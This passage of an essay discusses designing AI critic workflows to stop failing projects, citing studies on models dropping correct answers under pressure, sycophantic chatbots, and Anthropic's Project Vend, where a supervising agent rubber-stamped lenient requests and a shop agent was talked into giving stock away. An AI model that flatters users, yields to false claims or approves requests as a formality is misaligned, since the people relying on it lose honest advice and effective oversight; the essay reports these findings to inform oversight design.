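*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also suggests that the reviewer's ability matters. Models compared two versions of an answer, one of which had benefited from user feedback. A small model judging its own answers preferred that version 67.6% of the time, while a much stronger outside model preferred it 80.8% of the time. When a larger model had written the answers, it and the outside model each preferred that version about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

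A firm should therefore use a strong model from another company as the critic if it can, and treat agreement between the two models as weak reassurance. It also needs a standard outside both models to check them against, which for a project is the recorded threshold. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that, for computer code, a reviewer from a different company still cannot tell whether the code does what its owner wanted unless someone has written that down.

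### What happens when the manager objects

Models differ widely in how well they hold a correct position. *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a report by UNESCO and University College London in which researchers disputed models' correct answers about the climate. All 15 models gave up a significant share of those answers, most of them at the first objection. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) covers another study, in which seven models received the same false statement repeatedly. The most resistant model endorsed it in 0.08% of its responses, and the least resistant in 12.3%.

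Those questions had known answers, but a project's chances aren't known in advance, so a model may more easily change its estimate under pressure.

One remedy is to keep the manager out of the conversation. The firm would pass any new facts in the manager's written answer, with supporting documents, to a fresh session of the first model. For example, it would include a report that the new prototype passed a laboratory test but leave out the manager's 20 years in the industry. One reason to use a fresh session is that a second review in the same session scored worst of the ten methods Song tested.

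A model that never changed its estimate would be useless too, because the manager may be right about the prototype. Before using the model, the firm could test it by sending the same objection with and without new evidence. Only the version with evidence should change the estimate much.

The written answer also protects the project from mistaken criticism. *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* quotes an account of experiments with 1,372 participants, who accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. A tired manager might abandon a sound project because of a fluent but mistaken objection. Having to say which objections are wrong, and why, makes that less likely. The manager could have another chatbot write the answer, so the person who decides should also question the manager directly.

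### What the critic should argue

A general request for feedback may produce very little criticism. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewing research papers found only a small fraction of the planted errors and scored the papers higher than human reviewers had. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the share of errors they found. The critic should be told specifically to check the trial results, the remaining cost, the expected sales and the record of similar projects.

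The critic shouldn't have to propose another plan. United Way planners who read a plan and a counter-plan on their own produced timid compromises, and a manager reading the critic's output is in a similar position. But Denver stopped waiting for its automated baggage system only after consultants had found a workable substitute, so the firm should ask for exit options as a separate task. If one request covers both objections and alternatives, the model might omit an objection when it can't generate an alternative.

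Some AI critics only ask questions. The John Grill Institute for Project Leadership's *How AI steals our thinking* describes an AI tool used in its courses that responds with prompts such as "What are you not seeing?" The institute says its students think more deeply as a result, but reports no comparison group. In BIT's hotel experiment, direct advice apparently helped people and questions did not, so an AI critic of a failing project should state its objections.

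An objection carries no information if the critic objects to every project. The table shows how an objection or silence from other kinds of critics would change the estimated chance of success, again starting from 50%.

| Failing projects it objects to | Successful projects it objects to | Chance of success after an objection | Chance of success after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 50% | It is never silent |
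| 90% | 80% | 47% | 67% |
| 60% | 30% | 33% | 64% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% |

Only the last two critics could bring the estimate below the 40% threshold by objecting. This is why the review uses two models. The first may support or oppose the project, so its estimate is informative. The second always objects, so the reader should judge each of its arguments separately and give no weight to the objection itself.

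The firm can check both models by comparing the first model's estimates with what happened and counting how many of the second model's objections turned out to be true. A firm with only a few large projects will need years to learn much from this, and it will never learn how the projects it stopped would have ended.

### Who decides, and whether a rule can stop the project

The record should go to someone who did not approve the project and doesn't strongly favor it, since people who favor a project can escalate commitment to it even if they didn't choose it. That person also needs the authority to withhold the money. Detached people sometimes stop projects too early, so they should have to give their reasons in writing too.

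When the estimate falls below 40%, the assistant could freeze the remaining money until a named person releases it. This leaves room for judgment but requires someone to sign the decision to continue. It would be a better rule than cutting off funding automatically, which would be hard to justify when the estimate is close to 40%. Stopping saves an expected $18 million at 22% but only $1 million at 39%, and the model's estimate could easily be wrong by ten points. Greitemeyer and colleagues' work on divided groups and Simonson and Staw's work on minimum targets give some support for combining criticism with a target, although nobody has tested this combination.

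Approval can easily become a formality, and Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) shows how this can happen when the approver is an AI. The company had an AI agent called Claudius run small shops in its offices, where employees kept talking it into discounts. Anthropic then added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and approve financial decisions.

Discounts fell by about 80% under the supervisor, Seymour Cash. But it approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused, so its approval was weak evidence that a request was justified. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up the whole price of an item instead of the part that a discount gives up. Anthropic concluded that the supervisor had not helped much and might have done harm.

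The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to agree to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. According to To Vima's copy of a *Wall Street Journal* story, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days when the *Journal*'s reporters tried the shop, and the reporters staged a boardroom coup against Seymour Cash.

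A required procedure helped more. Claudius had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a request for a new product, and this made its offers more realistic. Anthropic also changed the models, tools and instructions during the project, so it can't say exactly how much each change contributed. Still, a firm with a limited budget should probably require outside facts before it pays for a second opinion from the same model.

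### Review features already on sale

Some office software already has one model check another's work. Microsoft announced such a feature, Critique, for Researcher, a Copilot agent that writes reports from the web and a company's own files. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026) describes how one model drafts the report and another reviews its sources, its completeness and whether evidence supports its main claims. Across 100 research tasks, adding the reviewer raised the score for breadth and depth by 3.33 points and the score for factual accuracy by 2.58.

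Such a reviewer might catch an unsupported sales forecast in an argument for continuing a project. But its job is to improve the report the user asked for. If a manager asks how to rescue the project, the result could be a better-sourced rescue plan that leaves out the option of stopping.

Another feature, Council, has an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each write a full report, and a third model summarizes where they differ. This could show a manager that the project's prospects are in dispute. But both models work from the manager's wording, so both reports could be biased in the same direction.

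The announcement said that Critique would be the default when users let the software choose a model. According to Microsoft's support page, however, users select it from a menu after an administrator has allowed Anthropic's models. In August 2026, Microsoft's roadmap entry *Critique in Researcher* (2026) still listed the feature as in development. When the critic is a menu option, a firm can make it available, but the manager decides whether to use it.

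### Whether people would keep it on

Many people would probably turn off an assistant's criticism if they could. Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 participants discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. According to Lee's (2026) account in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, participants whose chatbot validated their views enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those whose chatbot challenged them felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more detailed replies. The third chatbot, which had no special instructions, had much the same effects as the validating one. The experiment covered a single conversation and did not measure whether anyone made a better decision.

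Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had no AI, and the others held 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. People with the sycophantic version found it more helpful and understanding than people with the other versions found theirs, and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt more understood as the three weeks went on.

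Even so, 84.3% of the participants with an AI completed all 12 conversations, and dropout rates did not differ significantly among the three versions. Participants received a bonus for finishing, which probably kept some of them going. Employees are also paid to do things they don't enjoy, so they might keep using an AI critic if their firm required it, even if they would abandon an optional one.

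In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and choose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, so a large minority did not want the most agreeable AI. People who chose the sycophantic version tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version more often said that its advice was the most objective. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, whose decisions were mostly less personal, slightly preferred an ordinary chatbot to a more sycophantic one.

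Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that a choice of styles would be enough to prevent the harm, because so many people choose the sycophantic one. The people most committed to continuing a project also have the most reason to avoid a critic. The firm should therefore set a rule that triggers the review, for example whenever a project above a certain size misses a target or its managers request more money. Managers could evade the rule by splitting a project into smaller ones, so the size threshold should apply to the combined budget.

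The first model may also flatter the manager even if the firm doesn't ask it to. Ibrahim and colleagues had to use a second step to remove validating language from the neutral version's answers. The firm could ask the first model for a figure and a list of reasons, with no comment on the manager.

### Whom the assistant serves

The manager uses the assistant, but the firm pays for it. Their interests often match, since most managers want to know if their plan has a flaw. They diverge when a manager's promotion depends on the project's success but continuing is a bad bet for the firm. An assistant that served only the manager would write the most persuasive case for continued funding, while one that served only the firm would report the manager's doubts to the board.

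If managers expect such reports, they will tell the assistant less. They may leave out a failed trial, or discuss it with a chatbot on their own phones, where the firm's assistant can't challenge them. Written doubts can also end up in court, as Krafton's messages did. But if everything stays private, a manager who dislikes the assistant's frank assessment can still send the board a confident memo.

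A compromise is to keep managers' conversations with the assistant private and attach the safeguards to the request for money. A manager could explore doubts with the assistant and get help with a memo. But any request to continue would have to include the recorded threshold, the first model's original estimate and the written answers to the critic. The formal review would use project records and never private chats. The firm should tell managers this in advance and must keep its promise, because one leaked conversation could lead everyone to stop sharing doubts with the assistant.

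This arrangement assumes that somebody above the sponsor wants the truth. When the sponsor is the chief executive, as at Krafton, the person with the most to lose from the review may also control the software and the staff who run it. The record would then have to go directly to the board, and the chief executive should not be able to change the software's settings.
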